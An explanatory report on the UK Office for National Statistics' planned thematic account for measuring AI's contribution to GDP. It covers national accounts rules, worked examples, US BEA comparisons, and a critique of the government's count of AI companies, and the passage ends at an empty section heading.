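# The UK statistics office's plan for an AI thematic account

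## What the ONS announced, and how national accounts record AI today

On 21 September 2026, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) published *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. The article commits the ONS to developing a "thematic account" of artificial intelligence (AI) to measure AI's contribution to the UK economy. A thematic account is a table that splits and regroups items already in the national accounts to show one activity separately. The national accounts are the consistent set of statistics on a country's production, income, spending and wealth. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's size, comes from them.

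The ONS has not yet produced the account. It has published its approach but no results, in an article it describes as not official statistics. Any existing figure for AI's share of the UK economy therefore comes from another method.

The ONS starts from the view that AI is increasingly understood as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most industries, keeps improving, and changes how firms work. Electricity is the standard example. Statisticians could measure the electricity industry by adding up power stations' sales, but much of electricity's effect on output was in the factories that bought it, which produced more cloth or steel. If AI is similar, the sales of AI companies will capture only part of its effect.

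Nobody can yet settle the argument about AI and UK growth from official figures because, according to the ONS article, existing economic statistics lack "granularity and visibility" on AI. Their categories are too broad and combine AI with other things. The planned account is meant to fix some of this while staying consistent with the core principles of the national accounts. It will therefore show which parts of GDP as already defined involve AI, but it will not add things that GDP leaves out, such as the benefit people get from a free chatbot. The ONS has identified several product categories as relevant to AI. It still has to work out how to define AI, where to find the data, and how to treat AI whose producers or owners are outside the UK.

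James Benford (2026), the ONS's director-general for surveys and economic statistics, had announced the article in July, in *Firmer footing*, as the first of a series working towards the account. He also said that a wider plan for collecting better data on AI was due by March 2027, and that the ONS was working on this with the International Monetary Fund, the OECD and other national statistics offices. The improvement plan that the ONS (2026) published alongside *Firmer footing* lists the AI account among the main deliverables for the year ahead. Under the plan, the ONS will also restart the Digital Economy Survey, partly to measure AI's impact, beginning with tests of the questions and a pilot.

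The ONS has taken on this new commitment while cutting back other work. After a run of errors in 2025, it narrowed its work to protect its most important figures, for instance by pausing quarterly greenhouse gas statistics and scaling back its work on well-being. It asks users to treat the milestones in the plan as its current best assessment. Public debate about AI's effect on the economy is already under way. In August, Reuters' *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy's performance* (2026) reported that the information and communications sector had supplied almost half of the economy's growth in the second quarter. The present accounts cannot show whether that growth came from AI.

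### Three ways to add up GDP

GDP measures the value of what a country produces in a period, and statisticians can reach it by three routes. Take an invented case: a translation agency in Leeds that sells £1,000 of translations to households in a year and buys nothing from other firms. It pays its staff £800 and keeps £200 as profit. (The example ignores taxes such as VAT.)

The production approach adds up the gross value added (GVA) of every producer. GVA is the value of what a producer makes, less the goods and services used up in making it. The agency makes £1,000 of translations and uses up nothing, so its GVA is £1,000. The income approach adds up what people and firms earn from production, here £800 of wages and £200 of profit. The expenditure approach adds up final spending by households and government, investment and exports, then subtracts imports. Here the total is the £1,000 that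 households paid.

All three give £1,000 because each measures the same production in a different way. In real data they never quite agree, because they rest on different surveys and tax records. The ONS explains in its introduction to the Blue Book, the annual volume of the national accounts, that the UK gives priority to a single GDP figure drawn from all three. Early figures also change as fuller data arrive. The ONS's *GDP quarterly national accounts, UK* (2026), released on 30 September, revised growth in the second quarter from 0.4% to 0.5%.

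Statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP because household spending, investment and other spending include goods and services made abroad, and GDP is meant to count only what the UK makes. If a UK firm buys a £100 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by £100, and UK production doesn't change.

Most of the difficulty with AI comes from another distinction, between intermediate consumption and investment. Intermediate consumption is what a firm uses up in production within the period, such as electricity, stationery or a month's access to an online service. Investment, which national accountants call gross fixed capital formation, is spending on assets that a firm will use in production for more than a year, such as buildings, machines, servers and software. Intermediate consumption is deducted from the buyer's GVA, while investment counts as final spending and is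 not deducted, because the firm still has the asset. If two firms pay the same amount for nearly the same thing, one purchase may still count as intermediate consumption and the other as investment.

The ONS reconciles the three approaches once a year in the supply and use tables. A supply table shows how much of each product UK industries made and how much was imported. A use table shows where each product went: to industries as intermediate consumption, to households and government, into investment, or out as exports. For every product, total supply has to equal total use once both are valued at the same prices. If UK firms and foreign suppliers together sold £10 billion of some service but recorded purchases come to only £9 billion, some of the data are wrong, and the compilers have to find the error. This check is a large part of the appeal of building an AI account inside the national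 accounts, because estimates of AI sales would have to match estimates of AI purchases.

### Where AI sits now

UK GDP already includes AI under other names. The clearest guide is *Data centres and the UK National Accounts*, which the ONS released in August 2026 as part of the same series of work. It shows where each part of a data centre, the building full of computers on which AI models run, belongs in the accounts.

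A data centre's building counts as investment in "other buildings and structures", its servers and networking gear as investment in information and communications equipment, and its standalone racks and back-up generators as investment in other machinery. AI models count as investment in software, in the same category as operating software, cloud platforms, databases and payroll software. Electricity and cooling water are intermediate consumption. The services the centre sells, such as hosting or cloud computing, are part of its operator's output and GVA, and are intermediate consumption for the businesses that buy them. The engineers' pay is recorded under wages and the operator's earnings under profits. None of these categories separately identifies AI or data centres.

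The national accounts treat software, databases, and research and development as assets, but not raw data, which is also an ingredient of AI, according to the list of intangible investments in the UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024*. This treatment follows the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international rulebook. The UK still compiles GDP under the 2008 edition, which does not mention AI explicitly, though the ONS points out that computer software and research count as assets under it. The 2025 edition explicitly covers AI, data and cloud computing, and will make data an asset. The ONS hopes to publish experimental estimates of the value of data by the end of 2026.

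Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, economists at the University of Cambridge, point out that although the 2025 edition introduces AI as a distinct asset, statisticians still have to value AI investments, inputs and outputs. They also think official data poorly reflect how AI changes the way firms work. Making AI software a separate item is of little use unless statisticians also survey firms about how much of their software is AI.

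The Standard Industrial Classification (SIC) gives every UK business an industry code, with levels running from broad sections, such as information and communication, down to five-digit subclasses. AI has no code of its own. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence sector study methodological annex*, written for the first official study of AI companies, gives the lack of an AI code as its reason for using experimental methods. The government's *Industrial Strategy economic indicators methodology note, October to December 2025* also names AI as an example of a frontier industry that SIC codes do not always capture in full.

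A dedicated code would be of limited help, because the ONS gives each unit that answers its surveys the code of its dominant activity and records everything the unit does under that code. In its data centre article, the ONS gives the example of a property company that owns data centres. Data centres belong under code 63110, data processing and hosting. But the company answers the survey as a whole and its main business is property, so its spending on data centres counts as investment by the real estate industry. Similarly, if a bank writes its own fraud-detection model, the model counts as software investment by the financial sector.

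The ONS has revised the classification, but it does not expect to use the new version in the national accounts before the 2031 Blue Book. It also says the revision will not make data centres more visible, because the dominant-activity rule will still apply. The annual tables obscure data centres further because they show what industries use by two-digit code, which groups data processing and hosting with other information services.

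### An invented example: £100 of AI

Suppose the translation agency in Leeds spends £100 on an AI tool that drafts translations. It can take a monthly subscription that totals £100 over the year, buy a three-year licence for £100 upfront, or build the tool in-house by hiring a developer for £100. To isolate the bookkeeping, suppose at first that the tool changes nothing else, so the agency still sells £1,000 of translations and pays its translators £800. Without the tool, GDP in this small economy is £1,000.

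| How the agency gets the tool | Where the £100 goes in the accounts | GDP that year, all UK inputs | GDP that year, foreign inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly subscription | Intermediate consumption | £1,000 | £900 |
| Three-year licence | Investment in software | £1,100 | £1,000 |
| Built by its own staff | Investment in software | £1,100 | £1,060, if £40 of the cost is computing rented from abroad |

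In the subscription case, the agency uses up £100 of AI services to make its translations, so its GVA drops to £900 and its profit to £100. If the supplier is in the UK and has no purchases of its own, its GVA is £100 and the total is still £1,000. Value added has moved from the translation industry to the software industry, but GDP has not changed. The expenditure measure is also unchanged, because households still spend £1,000 on translations, and a service that one business sells to another is not final spending.

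If the supplier is in California, the agency's GVA is again £900, but no UK firm adds the other £100, so GDP is £900. The expenditure approach gives the same figure, because households spend £1,000 and £100 of that is subtracted as imports.

The ONS treats software that a firm holds under licence for more than a year as an asset, and software held for a year or less as intermediate consumption. The agency's three-year licence therefore counts as investment. Its GVA stays at £1,000 and its profit at £200, even though it has £100 less in the bank, because it has exchanged cash for an asset. If the supplier is in the UK, it adds £100 of GVA, and GDP is £1,100, made up of £1,000 of household spending and £100 of investment. If the supplier is in California, £100 of imports offsets the £100 of investment, and GDP is £1,000.

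The asset loses value over the three years as it wears out or goes out of date. GDP is called "gross" because it is measured before deducting this loss, which net domestic product subtracts.

**If the agency builds the tool in-house**, there is no sale and so no price to record. Statisticians usually value software a firm makes for itself at what it cost to make, and count it as both output and investment by the firm. The agency's output is now £1,000 of translations and £100 of software. Wages rise to £900, profit stays at £200, and GDP is £1,100. If the agency spends £60 on the developer and £40 on computing power rented from abroad, the software is still a £100 investment, but the £40 is an import, so GDP is £1,060.

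In the following year, the agency that built its tool pays no subscription, so its GVA is £1,000, against £900 for an agency that still subscribes. The statistics would show the builder as a more productive translation firm, but would not show that AI was involved. The ONS similarly observes that companies that build data centres for their own use earn no visible income from them, but should have lower costs, and therefore higher GVA, than if they paid someone else.

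The same £100 payment can therefore leave GDP anywhere between £900 and £1,100, depending on the contract and where the supplier is. This range comes from the accounting rules, so the £900 figure doesn't show that foreign AI makes the country poorer. The agency presumably bought the tool because it expected to gain from it. If the Californian subscription lets the same translators sell £1,150 of work instead of £1,000, the agency's GVA is £1,050, and GDP is £50 higher than it was without AI. That £50 is AI's contribution in the ordinary sense, but the accounts record it as translation. They include the £100 payment in imports of computer services, where it is not shown separately.

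The example overstates the UK supplier's GVA by assuming it has no costs. A British company that sells the agency a subscription may pass most of the money on to the owner of a foreign model. If £70 of the £100 goes abroad, the British company's GVA is £30, and GDP in the subscription case is £930. A UK company that develops its own model, however, adds to GDP during development, before any subscriber pays, because its spending on the model counts as software investment.

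The type of contract affects measured trends as well as levels. If British firms move from long licences to monthly subscriptions, measured software investment will fall even if they keep using the same software. Heavy spending on imported AI servers can push investment up sharply while adding little to GDP at the time. The ONS makes this point about imported computing equipment in its article on data centres, and adds that such equipment still increases the country's capital stock and so what it can produce later. Imports of computers and communications equipment rose by a combined £4.7 billion between 2024 and 2025, though the figures do not show how much of that was for AI.

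The ONS's approach is to regroup entries like these so that the AI in them can be seen. There are three alternatives. One is to count AI companies, as the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) does, with a total of more than 5,800. Another is to value AI output at constant quality, so that a better model at the same price counts as more output. The third is to measure how people and firms use AI and what changes when they do, which is closer to what Coyle and Poquiz recommend. The results depend heavily on what counts as AI, and on how much of it belongs to the UK when the chips, the models and the owners are abroad. Those two questions also affect whether AI can be said to be driving UK growth already, the question that has drawn most of the public attention.

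## The ONS approach: regrouping the national accounts to show AI

A thematic account only regroups figures that the ONS already compiles, so it adds nothing to GDP. The method's main strength is that the AI part and the rest must sum to the published total, which would let the ONS state AI's value added as a share of GDP and compare it with the share of farming or banking. US statisticians already do this for other subjects. In *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, report that the marine economy made up 1.8% of US GDP in 2022 and the digital economy 10.0%.

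Measuring value added also avoids double counting. Suppose a British developer sells access to its model for £100 to a company that builds an app on it, and the company sells the app to a customer for £300. The two firms' revenues total £400. But the developer adds £100 of value (assuming it buys no inputs) and the app maker adds £200, for a total of £300, the price the customer paid. AI involves long chains of such sales, from chips to computing power to models to applications, so total AI revenue can be far higher than what the producers add to GDP.

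Other countries compile GDP under the same international rules, so a UK figure for AI could in principle be compared with a foreign one, provided both countries define AI the same way. Shares from different thematic accounts cannot be added together, because most AI production would also fall inside the digital economy.

### Thematic, extended and satellite accounts

Statisticians used to call all tables of this kind satellite accounts, and many still do. The ONS explains that the old term covered both thematic accounts and what statisticians now call extended accounts. BEA uses the term for its marine and digital accounts, and the ONS files its AI article under "Satellite accounts" on its website. The UK also has Tourism and Sport Satellite Accounts, both listed in the statistics workplan of the DCMS, the government department for culture, media and sport.

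An extended account goes beyond the core rules of the national accounts. The ONS gives the example of its environmental accounts, which follow national accounts principles but also record physical quantities such as energy use and emissions. A thematic account only regroups the monetary values in the national accounts, so it would include what data centre operators paid for electricity, as intermediate consumption, but not how much they used. An extended account can include that quantity, which the UK's energy department estimates at 4.5 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 2% of the electricity that Great Britain took from the grid and 41% more than in 2020.

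The other obvious use for an extended account of AI is to value free services, such as free chatbots. Statisticians could try to do this by asking people how much money they would want to give one up for a month. The resulting total would no longer be comparable with GDP, and it would depend heavily on the wording of the question.

The ONS has chosen a thematic account, which leaves out such benefits but produces a figure that reconciles with GDP. This seems the right choice for a first official account, because the public argument is mostly about GDP growth, and a figure that can't be compared with GDP would not help to settle it.

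### Compiling the account, with one product as an example

The ONS has taken the first step, choosing AI-relevant products, and has explained its choices. The later steps described here are general practice, and the ONS may do them differently. Highfill and colleagues summarise that practice for BEA. Statisticians identify the relevant products in the supply and use tables, isolate the relevant share of each, then use the tables to work out which industries made them and what that contributed to GDP, output, employment and pay.

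Compilers start with products because companies often combine AI with other activities. A fraud-detection model that a bank builds for itself is hidden in the industry figures for finance, but the supply table can still record it as software. The product categories vary oddly in detail. Highfill and colleagues point out that the US tables distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but have one category for all engineering services. No US category covers only AI.

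Take an invented product category, "business software and cloud services", with UK output of £8 billion and imports of £2 billion. (The example ignores taxes and retailers' margins.)

**Estimating the AI share.** Suppose a survey of UK suppliers suggests that 10% of their output is AI, and trade data combined with foreign suppliers' accounts suggest that 35% of imports are AI. AI supply is then £1,500 million, made up of £800 million of UK output and £700 million of imports. The compilers also need to know who bought it, so they estimate an AI share for each type of use.

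| Invented figures, £ million | Whole product | AI part, first estimate | AI part, after balancing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK output | 8,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Imports | 2,000 | 700 | 700 |
| **Total supply** | **10,000** | **1,500** | **1,500** |
| Intermediate consumption | 5,500 | 750 | 900 |
| Household consumption | 600 | 150 | 150 |
| Government consumption | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Investment | 2,300 | 230 | 230 |
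| Exports | 1,500 | 200 | 200 |
| **Total use** | **10,000** | **1,350** | **1,500** |

Government consumption is small here because the AI subscriptions a ministry uses to produce public services count as intermediate consumption. The £20 million represents things the government buys for people to use themselves, such as a therapy app that the health service gives to patients.

**Balancing supply and use.** In the first estimates, the supply of AI exceeds its recorded use by £150 million. The survey of buyers may have missed subscriptions that staff put on company cards, in which case intermediate consumption should rise to £900 million, as in the last column. Or suppliers may have exaggerated, since software firms have commercial reasons to describe ordinary software as AI, in which case the supply figures should fall. The compilers have to judge which estimate is wrong, because the tables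 show only that the two conflict.

This check works only if the compilers estimate the AI shares of supply and use separately. If they saved effort by applying a single share of 15% to every line, the table would balance automatically, because supply and use of the whole product are already equal. Total AI supply would still be £1,500 million, but UK output of AI would be £1,200 million instead of £800 million, and imports £300 million instead of £700 million. A balanced table is therefore weak evidence that the AI figures are right, unless the ONS also publishes how it estimated the shares.

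**Deriving value added.** Compilers calculate GVA by deducting inputs from output. They seldom know the inputs for the AI part of an industry, so they commonly assume that it uses inputs in the same proportion as the whole industry. If that proportion is 45%, UK producers of this AI used £360 million of inputs to produce £800 million of output, and their GVA is £440 million. If AI producers rent much more computing power than other software firms, and inputs are 65% of output, GVA is only £280 million. With the single 15% share and the 45% input ratio, GVA would be £660 million. Estimates of GVA from the same £1,500 million of AI supply can therefore differ by a factor of more than two, depending on the assumptions.

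Spending figures cannot replace this step, because final spending on a single product less imports does not generally equal its value added. In the example, final purchases of AI by households, government, investors and foreign customers total £600 million. Subtracting £700 million of imports leaves minus £100 million, although UK producers plainly added value. The expenditure approach gives the right answer for the whole economy because the AI that businesses use up is part of the value of whatever they go on to sell. It is therefore wrong to present AI investment less AI imports as AI's contribution to GDP.

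Compilers repeat the exercise for every product on the list and add up the GVA. They can then show AI by industry, and estimate how many people produce it and what they earn. They may also convert the figures to constant prices, so that growth in the account reflects a larger volume of AI and not just higher prices.

### The ONS timetable

The September article sets out a roadmap for the account, and the ONS has given dates for much of the surrounding work. It intends to build the account in the same year as it prepares the wider plan for AI data that Benford announced. The Digital Economy Survey, which could supply new data, is only now restarting, so the first version of the account will probably rely largely on data the ONS already has.

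Some improvements should arrive sooner. The ONS is bringing its Annual Survey of Goods and Services into the national accounts this year, which Benford expects to significantly improve measurement of the UK service sector. Because firms get much of their AI as an online service, this could help the account more than a dedicated AI survey would. The ONS also expected to publish a new classification of products by December 2026. The account starts from products, so this classification matters more to it than the industry codes do, but its value will depend on whether businesses can report AI separately.

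The new international rules will take longer. In December 2025, two ONS officials, McKeown and Fitzner, described a roadmap to 2030 for the office's priority changes, including treating data as an asset and covering digital activity better. In April 2026 the ONS was still working out which of the new standards it could implement by 2030 to 2031. The first versions of the AI account will therefore probably be published alongside GDP figures compiled under the 2008 rules.

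The account is also likely to lag behind events, because the annual balancing of the supply and use tables needs detailed surveys. This year's changes to the national accounts affect GDP up to 2024, and the Sport Satellite Account also runs to 2024. BEA was somewhat quicker with its digital economy account, publishing figures for 2022 in December 2023, according to its *Digital Economy* page. If the AI account follows the same cycle as the UK's other detailed tables, it will describe AI production from roughly two years before publication. That delay would be tolerable for tourism, but AI products and their leading suppliers can change within months, so ministers will need other sources to find out how AI is affecting the economy this year.

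### BEA's work on AI production

The nearest counterpart abroad is at BEA. In January 2025 it published a working paper, *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, which Highfill and colleagues summarised in April 2026. They explain how BEA could build a satellite account for AI production but do not estimate how large that production is. Another BEA paper on AI and productivity, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026), also notes that no line item in the US accounts identifies AI.

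Highfill and colleagues suggest starting with chip manufacturing, software publishing, computer and data services, and research and development. In the US tables, each of these combines AI with other production, so most of their article is about where BEA could find the AI shares.

US trade data have dozens of semiconductor categories, but these mix AI chips with others. BEA could buy estimates from International Data Corporation, a private research firm that tracks AI revenue, though it might not have the money. It could also use the annual reports of companies such as Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. These reports cover worldwide revenue, including from chips made abroad, whereas GDP counts only production at home, a drawback the article doesn't discuss.

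For software, BEA could use data on employment and wages in occupations such as data scientist, software tester and database architect. People in these jobs also do work unrelated to AI, so Highfill and colleagues propose using the data to follow trends and check other estimates. They also point to a survey of business research that first included questions about AI in 2019, when 2,590 companies reported spending on AI research. The survey has not included these questions consistently since, which makes it hard to build a series. Price data are also missing, and Highfill and colleagues think the choice of price index could substantially change measured growth, especially for chips and servers.

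The UK has rough equivalents of some of these sources. The statistics regulator accredited its survey of business research and development in June 2026, and its Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings records occupations. Either could help separate AI from other activity, but with the same weaknesses as the US sources. Adding AI questions to official surveys would produce better data, but Highfill and colleagues warn that this would take many years. The early accounts in both countries will therefore probably depend on private data and proxies for their most important numbers.

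BEA may nevertheless publish a figure before the ONS does. In June 2026 its director, Vipin Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy "this year". He said AI production includes data centre construction, algorithm development, energy use and other activities. That sounds broader than the list Highfill and colleagues start from, since they say only that one could argue for including data centre construction.

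The choice could change the result a great deal. If construction counts, a country in the middle of a building boom will appear to have a large AI economy even if it sells few AI services, and its AI economy will shrink when the building stops. If the US figure includes construction and the UK figure leaves it out, comparing the two shares of GDP would be misleading, even though both offices had followed the international rules. Both offices can fix this by publishing their accounts in separate parts, so that users can add up the same parts for each country.

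### Whether to repair the core statistics first

Problems in the ONS's most important statistics are a serious reason not to start an AI account yet. Low response rates damaged the Labour Force Survey, the source of the unemployment rate, so badly that the ONS suspended its publication in October 2023. Statistics on trade, consumer prices and producer prices also contained errors. In June 2025 the ONS acknowledged these problems and expressed regret for them in a plan to repair its economic statistics, with a further £10 million and about 150 people moved to the core statistics. The ONS published the plan alongside an independent review of the office by Sir Robert Devereux, as WiredGov reported.

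The Office for Statistics Regulation had also reviewed the ONS's economic statistics. According to the ONS's summary, the regulator found that the ONS had struggled to maintain real-terms funding for core work, replace old computer systems, keep experienced staff and act on early warnings. The regulator attributed the funding problem partly to staff moving to pandemic work and partly to major new programmes such as the Integrated Data Service, which the ONS has since closed. This is the best evidence for the objection, because an AI account is also new work that competes for skilled people. Even well-planned new work can harm existing statistics. The ONS says that in May 2026 a systems error sent too many interviewers to the replacement for the Labour Force Survey, and response rates in the existing survey fell for more than a month.

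The AI account also depends on some of the statistics most in need of improvement. Much foreign AI enters the accounts through trade in services, and McKeown and Fitzner reported high staff turnover in the team responsible for those statistics. In July 2026 the ONS said recruitment delays in that team and the balance of payments team would push some milestones past March 2027. It had also postponed adding questions about globalisation to its new annual business survey and put a full overhaul of business price statistics on hold.

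If the compilers in the invented example knew total AI purchases accurately but underestimated AI imports by £200 million, they would balance the table by attributing that £200 million to UK producers. This would overstate the producers' GVA by 25%, raising it from £440 million to £550 million.

In December 2025, McKeown and Fitzner counted only five of the financial year's 40 milestones as delivered, with another five at risk. By July 2026, however, there were signs that the repairs were working. The ONS had made no corrections to higher-impact errors that year, and corrections to lower-impact errors had fallen from 31 in the three months to February to 17 in the three months to May. Staff numbers for surveys and economic statistics (counted as full-time posts) had risen from 2,875 to 3,298, against a target of 3,735.

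The contrary view is that a statistics office can restore its old figures and still fail to measure what matters. *Better Statistics, Better Government* (2026), from the former prime minister's think tank, the Tony Blair Institute, supports the effort to restore reliability but warns that a reform programme aimed mainly at past failures would leave the system unprepared for rapid change, above all from AI. The ONS's user survey offers slight support for this view. The share of economic statistics users who agreed that the statistics were relevant to the main issues of the day fell from 82% to 78% in a year, but the latest survey had only 135 responses in all, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

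The institute's argument supports measuring AI, but not necessarily through a thematic account. Its paper, published in March 2026 before the ONS announced the account, proposes a permanent "AI Transformation Tracker". The tracker would follow how firms, workers and public services adopt AI and what happens to them, early enough for ministers to respond. The institute also wants a frequently updated classification of industries. A thematic account is slower and measures the production and purchase of AI more directly than its effects.

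In the same paper, the Tony Blair Institute reports that first quarterly estimates since 2007 have implied average UK growth of 0.76% a year, while revised figures put it at 1.34%. The institute uses this to argue for bringing more commercial data into GDP. But the gap of almost 0.6 percentage points also helps the other side, because AI's contribution to growth could well be smaller than that. If so, early GDP figures would be a poor basis for judging AI's contribution, however well the ONS separated AI from everything else.

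Benford considers restoring quality the most pressing task and keeping the methods relevant a medium-term one, with first steps this year. That order is defensible as long as the AI account stays small at first. The account most needs more detail on services, reliable figures for trade in services and better price indices, all of which would improve GDP estimates even if the ONS never finished the account. Taking staff off that work to refine an estimate of AI's share would be much harder to justify.

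## Counting AI companies: the government's sector studies

The government already estimates the size of the UK's AI sector by listing AI companies and estimating what each one earns from AI. In its latest study, from September 2025, it counted 5,862 AI companies in 2024. It put their AI revenue at £23.9 billion, their AI workforce at 86,139 and their GVA from AI at £11.8 billion. The consultancy Perspective Economics led the work for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with partners including Glass.ai, which uses software to read company websites.

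The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) now runs the series. The web page for BIST's *Artificial Intelligence sector study* mentions estimates up to 2025, but the list of AI companies the government was using in June 2026 still came from 2024 data.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies | 3,170 | 3,713 | 5,862 |
| AI jobs | 50,040 | 64,539 | 86,139 |
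| AI revenue, £ billion | 10.6 | 14.2 | 23.9 |
| – from companies that mainly sell AI | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| – from companies that sell AI among other things | 5.4 | 9.7 | 19.0 |
| GVA from AI, £ billion | 3.7 | 5.8 | 11.8 |

### From websites to GVA

The researchers first compile a long list by searching websites, news and social media for companies that match a set of AI keywords, and by adding names from commercial databases and records of public research grants.

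Keyword searches alone would pick up companies that mention AI but don't offer it, so the researchers also run longer descriptions of each company through language models to work out what it offers. A company qualifies if it provides AI infrastructure, develops AI products or sells AI services. The researchers tightened the criteria for the 2024 edition because so many companies had started mentioning AI in their marketing.

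They then split the list into "dedicated" companies, such as Google DeepMind, which get their main revenue from their own AI technology, and "diversified" companies, which sell AI as part of a broader business. In 2024 there were 3,292 dedicated companies and 2,570 diversified ones.

The last step is to estimate revenue, jobs and GVA, using company accounts where they exist and modelling otherwise. For the first edition, the study team and DSIT analysts also checked key data such as revenue and employment by hand, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study methodological annex*. The study counts everything a dedicated company does as AI. For a diversified company, the researchers use Glass.ai's web data to estimate how many of its staff work on AI, and assign revenue and GVA in proportion. For example, if 100 of a hypothetical consulting firm's 2,000 staff seem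 to work on AI, the study counts 5% of its £400 million revenue, or £20 million.

### The case for a list

This method needs no industry code for AI, so the government didn't have to wait for a new classification. DSIT's *Digital and Technologies Sector Statistics* (2026) makes the case for company lists in general. Companies working on a frontier technology are usually spread across many industry codes and are a small minority in each, so any set of codes will leave out some of them and include many unrelated companies.

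DSIT tested how well industry codes identify the whole digital and technology sector, which it defines with a list of 107,082 companies. The 22 codes that best matched the list missed 21% of the listed companies, and 61% of the companies they captured were not on the list. The 61% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because DSIT had built most of the list by selecting companies by industry code and then dropping those without a website. A software contractor with no website therefore counts as an error in the codes, even though it belongs to the digital sector.

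A list also shows where the companies are and what they do. About 75% of the registered offices are in London, the South East and the East of England, although a registered office is a legal address and the work may happen somewhere else. Among AI companies in automotive and transport, 43% are outside these regions. Only 3% of the companies develop large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, while 26% work with computer vision. The ONS could not get this detail from the supply and use tables.

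Researchers can also match a list of AI companies to other data. *Code, capital, and clusters* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, combines Glass.ai's data with ONS and Companies House records. It finds that a company's size and how far it specialises in AI are the main influences on its revenue.

### The AI revenue of diversified companies

Diversified companies account for 79% of the AI revenue in the study, so the total depends mostly on the staff-share method. Any error in the number of AI staff causes a proportional error in a company's estimated AI revenue. If only 50 people at the consulting firm actually work on AI, the estimate should be £10 million, not £20 million.

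Even if the staff count is right, the method assumes that an AI worker brings in as much as anyone else at the company. The study's totals give some reason to doubt this. They imply about £342,000 of revenue per AI worker at diversified companies, compared with £160,000 at dedicated ones. For GVA, the figures are roughly £173,000 and £72,000.

Part of the gap is probably real, since many dedicated companies are start-ups with few sales, and large companies tend to be more productive. But the method would produce a gap even if the AI work were identical at both kinds of company. A stock exchange, for example, can make large profits per employee from running a market, and the method credits its AI staff with a share of those profits. If AI workers at diversified companies added only as much as those at dedicated ones, total GVA would be about £6 billion instead of £11.8 billion. That is probably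 too low, but it shows how much the total depends on the way the method treats diversified companies.

Leaving out the staff-share step would change the result even more. The Data City's *UK AI Industry RTIC*, a commercial list also built from web text, has only 3,188 companies but reports a combined turnover of £79.9 billion and 364,624 employees. The totals are most likely higher because The Data City counts all of each company's turnover and staff, including those unrelated to AI.

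### New companies or new labels

The number of AI companies rose by 17% in 2023, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2023*, and then by 58% in 2024. Newly founded companies cannot account for all of the second increase. The list grew by 2,149 companies, but the most new AI companies registered in a single year is about 650, in 2023. Even if 2024 matched that record, and none of the companies founded in 2023 were already on the list, at least 800 of the additions must have been older companies. Presumably some had started selling AI, while others had only started to mention it or had been missed by the researchers before. Glass.ai's coverage of the web also improved between the two editions.

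Companies with fewer than ten employees made up 91% of the net increase in the number of AI companies, but they earn only 2% of all AI revenue. Large companies accounted for about £9.0 billion of the £9.7 billion rise in revenue. A further 165 large companies joined the list in 2024, which Perspective Economics attributes partly to new AI services and partly to changes in how companies describe what they sell. It accepts that some of the revenue growth comes from relabelling, such as calling data analytics AI.

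One good check on this is the group of 2,116 companies that have been on the list since 2022. Their AI revenue rose from £9.2 billion to £15.4 billion in two years, so additions to the list explain only about half of the total increase. But relabelling can also happen inside a company already on the list, because its AI revenue goes up whenever more of its staff appear to work on AI.

Dedicated AI companies have less room to relabel revenue as AI, since all of their revenue already counts. Their number grew by 72% between 2022 and 2024, but their combined revenue fell from £5.2 billion to £4.9 billion, before allowing for inflation. This fall does not show that AI sales were shrinking, because about 100 dedicated companies dropped off the list after 2023 when their status changed, and customers may well have been buying more AI from large, established suppliers. But all of the growth in AI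 revenue since 2022 comes from companies that also do other business, and their AI revenue is the easiest part of the estimate to inflate.

The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026*, which uses a similar method, also suggests that a company count is a poor guide to growth. The number of cyber security companies rose by 20% in a year, but revenue rose by 11% and jobs by only 3%.

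### Companies that use AI but do not sell it

The study leaves out companies that only use AI developed by others. The translation agency in Leeds would not be on the list, even if its AI subscription let it sell much more work. A bank that builds a fraud-detection model only for its own use doesn't seem to qualify either, because it offers no AI product or service, although the national accounts record the model as investment. The government covers AI users separately, most recently in BIST's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026).

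Perspective Economics acknowledges that it is getting harder to distinguish selling AI from using it. Suppose the agency sets up a web page that runs on its AI subscription and calls itself an AI translation platform. It could then qualify as a developer of AI products, and part of its existing revenue would count as AI revenue, even if its translators did the same work with the same tool as before.

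### Why £11.8 billion is not a share of GDP

Dividing the study's GVA figure by the GVA of the whole economy gives a little under 0.5%, but the UK government advises against similar comparisons. It asks users of its *Digital and Technologies Sector* (2026), which draws on the AI list among others, not to compare the results directly with sectors defined by industry codes or with other countries.

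GVA drawn from company accounts can differ from GVA in the national accounts, especially for a company that is building a model. Suppose a start-up sells £1 million of services, buys nothing from other companies and pays its developers £5 million to build a model. If it treats the developers' pay as a running cost, its accounts show £5 million of wages and a £4 million loss, so its GVA is £1 million. National accountants would also count the model as £5 million of output, and put GVA at £6 million. The government's own figures show very low GVA for small and medium-sized frontier technology companies, which it says probably reflects this kind of failure to recognise intangible assets.

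The annual changes in GVA also look unreliable. Among dedicated companies, GVA rose by 83% in 2024 while revenue rose by 9%. If both figures are right, these companies' spending on inputs fell from about £3.3 billion to £2.7 billion, even though the list gained more than a thousand dedicated companies that year. Noise in the modelling is a more plausible explanation for the jump in GVA.

Politicians have nevertheless used such growth rates. Computer Weekly's *UK AI sector balloons by 85% to 5,800 companies* quoted the minister's foreword as saying that the AI sector had grown 150 times faster than the economy since 2022. The version on the government's website no longer has the sentence. AI GVA rose by 219% over those two years, so the claim implies that the economy grew by only about 1.5%, yet the study gives 4.6% for the whole economy in a single year. Besides relying on a list with known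 problems, the claim probably compared AI growth that included inflation with economic growth that excluded it.

### What the list could supply to the thematic account

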